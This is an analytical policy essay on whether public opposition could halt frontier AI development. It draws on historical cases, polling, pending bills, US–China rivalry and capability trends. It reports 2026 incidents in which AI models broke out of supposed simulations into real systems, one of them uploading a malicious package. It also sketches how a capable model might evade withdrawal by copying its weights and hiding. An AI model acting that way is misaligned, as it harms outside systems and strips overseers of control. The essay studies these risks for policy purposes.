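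Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of frontier AI companies want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The SST's opponents never had the support of Boeing's managers. The AI leaders' statements make it harder to dismiss the danger as a fantasy, but they don't reliably show what their companies will accept. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models a few years ago, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but its president now helps fund a campaign against candidates who favour strict rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might even make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

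The AI industry has also become a much stronger opponent. In 2023, Harrison thought AI companies were probably lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies had. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. In August 2025, a single political fund, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million.

### Veto points and private money

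Only a few companies develop frontier AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five, and they rely on a small number of chip suppliers, above all Nvidia. A government would find it much easier to stop these companies than to police thousands of farmers.

Opponents first need a decision they can win, though. Congress ended the SST by refusing to pay for it, but private investors pay for frontier models. No federal law requires a company to get a general licence before training or releasing one. But the White House seems to have some control in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

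Informal control of this kind could produce a de facto moratorium like the EU's on GM crops. But it depends almost entirely on the president, and Trump opposes a slowdown. A stop ordered by one official is also easy to undo, as the short pause on data center permits in Texas showed.

How much power a licensing law gave opponents would depend on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement only has force if the government's testing agency, CAISI, has the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. That is true if a company can go ahead when the tests are late. If the company has to wait, a staff shortage would delay models whether or not anyone considered them dangerous, and opponents could achieve a great deal by opposing funding for the agency.

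A rule on release would also let a company keep training a stronger model and use it for its own research. The SAFE AI Act matters here because it would require tests before internal use too. No American veto point can block open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone with enough computers can run and alter a copy. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading American models.

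### What users would lose

A halt on new models would take nothing away from people who use AI now, because the existing models would keep running. Harrison made this argument in 2023, and it is stronger today because the existing models can do much more. Many daily users are also worried about AI. In a survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48 percent of them said so, compared with half of all Americans.

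Existing models can do today's work, but they are only a partial substitute for later models because they can't provide whatever those models would have discovered. Many Americans expect scientific advances from AI, according to CBS News. A patient waiting for a new treatment might reasonably see a halt as a serious loss. Such patients would be hard to organise politically, because nobody knows in advance which of them a future model would have helped. Companies that had borrowed money expecting better models might also raise prices or cut free services.

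A reversal would meet much more resistance than it did with GM foods. Shoppers got nothing out of the first GM foods, but Americans use chatbots more than ever, according to Pew Research Center. Businesses have also rebuilt their work around chatbots. The table marks "early stage" as disputed because AI in general is long past that stage, but the next generation of models has no users yet.

### Rivalry with China

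The main argument against an American halt is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump gives this reason for refusing to slow down. Unlike the eight earlier technologies, much more capable AI might give a country a decisive advantage in weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks. The public finds the argument less compelling than the president does. Slightly under half of Americans consider competition with China a highly important goal for AI policy, while about 80 percent consider keeping AI under human control highly important.

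How much time the United States could lose without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. If the Chinese site doubled its capacity every year and the American one did not grow, the Chinese site would need almost four years to catch up. The doubling rate is hypothetical, and comparing two sites does not measure the two countries' total computing capacity.

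The American lead over China is much smaller in models than in computing power, with Chinese developers only months behind. This may be partly because they can study and imitate each new American model. A halt would leave them with less to copy, but they would still have the methods that are already public. They can also get chips that the United States does not want them to have. In December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it.

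Harrison answers the rivalry argument by noting that countries have given up strategic technologies before, as Sweden did with its nuclear weapons programme. But other powers informally protected Sweden, and it had no hope of leading the arms race, so it is a weak precedent for the country that leads in AI. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. Each side accepted limits because the other did, and each could check some of them, for instance by using satellites to count missiles. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but it is much harder to tell from outside what their computers are doing.

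Acting alone would also achieve less than it would have with CFCs. If the main danger from AI is that someone loses control of a very capable system, an American halt removes only the American share of that risk, and a careless developer elsewhere could cause the same catastrophe. This is a good argument for seeking an agreement with China but a weaker one against a short pause, because if the United States leads by even a few months, it could spend that time on safety without falling behind.

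### The incidents of 2026

AI had several possible trigger events in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes as having unprecedented cyber capabilities. Between the end of July and early September, the company disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar break-ins by models from Meta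 and Google.

Public opinion seems to have moved very little in response. In February, before the incidents, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In September, the figure in Labow's poll was 64 percent. Pew had also let people answer "not sure", which 16 percent did, and among those who gave an opinion the February figure was 75 percent. The two pollsters use different methods, so the lower September figure does not prove that worry fell, but there is no sign of a jump. The share of Americans who say AI makes them angry did rise in the Rutgers survey, from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, though nobody can tell how much of that rise came before the incidents.

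Policy changed more. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump's officials after the Mythos announcement. For months beforehand, they had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and mostly tried to override state safety laws. The first FRONTIER Act followed in July. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

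The reaction to the AI incidents looks more like Germany after Fukushima than Europe during the GM dispute, because most people were already uneasy and the incidents mainly changed what politicians were willing to do. But the German government closed eight reactors within days, while the AI incidents have so far led to tests, audits and draft laws. Nobody died in the AI incidents, and most people never noticed any effect. The approaching election and the fight over data centers probably also pushed politicians to act.

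### Thirteen doublings

AI changes during an opposition campaign. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the change by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that this length was up to 27 hours for the best public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

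The campaign against the SST took four years, from the founding of the Citizens League in March 1967 to the Senate vote in March 1971. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks would double in length about 13 times over four years, becoming roughly 10,000 times longer. Twenty-seven hours would become about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work for one person. The table shows the same calculation for other periods.

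| Period | Months | Doublings | Tasks become longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima accident to the German law, 2011 | 3.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| December 2026 to the next president's inauguration | 25.5 | 7 | 140 |
| First GM soybeans in Europe to the declarations of June 1999 | about 31 | 8 to 9 | 390 |
| Campaign against the SST | 48 | 13 | 10,000 |

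The last rows are not forecasts, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks and progress could slow if chips, electricity or money run short. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, a four-year campaign would cover about seven doublings, a factor of roughly 120. The doubling time could also shorten as AI does more of the research. The Boeing 2707 only got heavier during the campaign against the SST, but on any of these assumptions AI models would become far more capable over a campaign of that length.

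Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima shows that a government can act in less time than it takes for the length of tasks AI models can complete to double. But that decision followed 36 years of campaigning, and AI's opponents have been campaigning for only about three. The bills now in Congress could give politicians a finished text to adopt after a serious incident, as the German law of 2002 did. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but by the time its other measures applied, models might complete tasks that take a person five months.

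Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British abolitionists, who changed public opinion quickly even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. As Transformer notes, it still took them 20 years to end the slave trade and another three decades to abolish slavery itself.

### Stopping a model that is already in use

Once a government has won the political fight to close a nuclear reactor, the operator shuts it down and it stays shut down. Opponents of AI can't be sure that a political victory would be enough, because a sufficiently capable system might resist or evade being withdrawn.

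At present a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers by switching it off. To keep running, the model would have to copy its weights to other machines, find enough powerful chips, and either keep the copy hidden or persuade somebody to protect it. People would have a chance to notice each step. But some of the steps would be easier for a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, and the number of suitable machines grows every year.

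The incidents of 2026 are only indirect evidence on this. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined, and the models were carrying out tasks people had given them, not trying to avoid being shut down. The cases do show that a model can act in the real world while its developer believes it is confined to a test, which is one thing an escape would require.

This could make a trigger event less useful to opponents of AI than it was to opponents of nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power could wait for an accident because the other reactors would still be there to close afterwards. If the event that turned governments against AI were a system that people could no longer control, it would be too late to use the usual veto points. Opponents would have to win on the basis of smaller warnings, such as the break-ins of 2026, which have so far led to much milder measures.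 They would also have to stop dangerous models before companies used them internally, not just before release.

Resistance by the models is the least certain obstacle to a reversal. People and businesses already depend on the current models, and nobody can recall the open-weight models already released. These two obstacles would cause most of the difficulty if a government ordered a withdrawal today.

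### The strongest case that opposition could stop frontier development

Opponents would need to stop only about five US companies, and most Americans in both parties already think AI is moving too fast. They could leave existing models alone, so a billion users would keep what they have. Leaders of the companies have asked for a slowdown, which makes it hard for politicians to call the idea extreme. The White House already has some control over releases, and a president who wanted to stop new models could probably begin by withholding approval, as European ministers did with GM crops.

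Politics could also change suddenly. Harrison's doubts in 2023 were mostly about a lack of allies, but three years later Congress has several bills that would let the government block a model. Hashim and colleagues cite a Transformer poll in which voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. If a serious incident killed people, the public would already distrust the industry, and the necessary laws would be partly written. The United States has far more computing power than China, so it could stop first and use the pause to negotiate, using its control over advanced chips as leverage.

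### The strongest case that it could not

Every successful campaign among the earlier cases stopped something its country could do without. A government that believes AI will decide who dominates the next century will not treat it like an airliner or a maize variety. Many people worry about AI, but not strongly, and polls find less support for stopping it than for slowing it. Most of the opponents' allies in Congress want tests and audits. Such laws could make frontier AI more acceptable and therefore harder to stop, much as the EU's labelling rules were meant to let GM approvals resume.

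Opponents would also have to win quickly and keep winning. Trump can veto a federal halt until January 2029. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about seven times before then. By that point, governments and armies may depend on work done by AI, and the industry will have more money to fight a halt. An American halt would not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models would keep improving. If a one-year pause ended with China in the lead, it would probably discredit the idea of another pause.

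The argument that public opposition could not stop AI is much stronger for a permanent, worldwide halt than for a temporary American one. A worldwide halt would require an agreement with China, which no campaign in the earlier cases needed. A temporary American halt would require a frightening incident and a president willing to act on it. Angela Merkel had defended nuclear power for years, but she reversed course within three days of the Fukushima accident.
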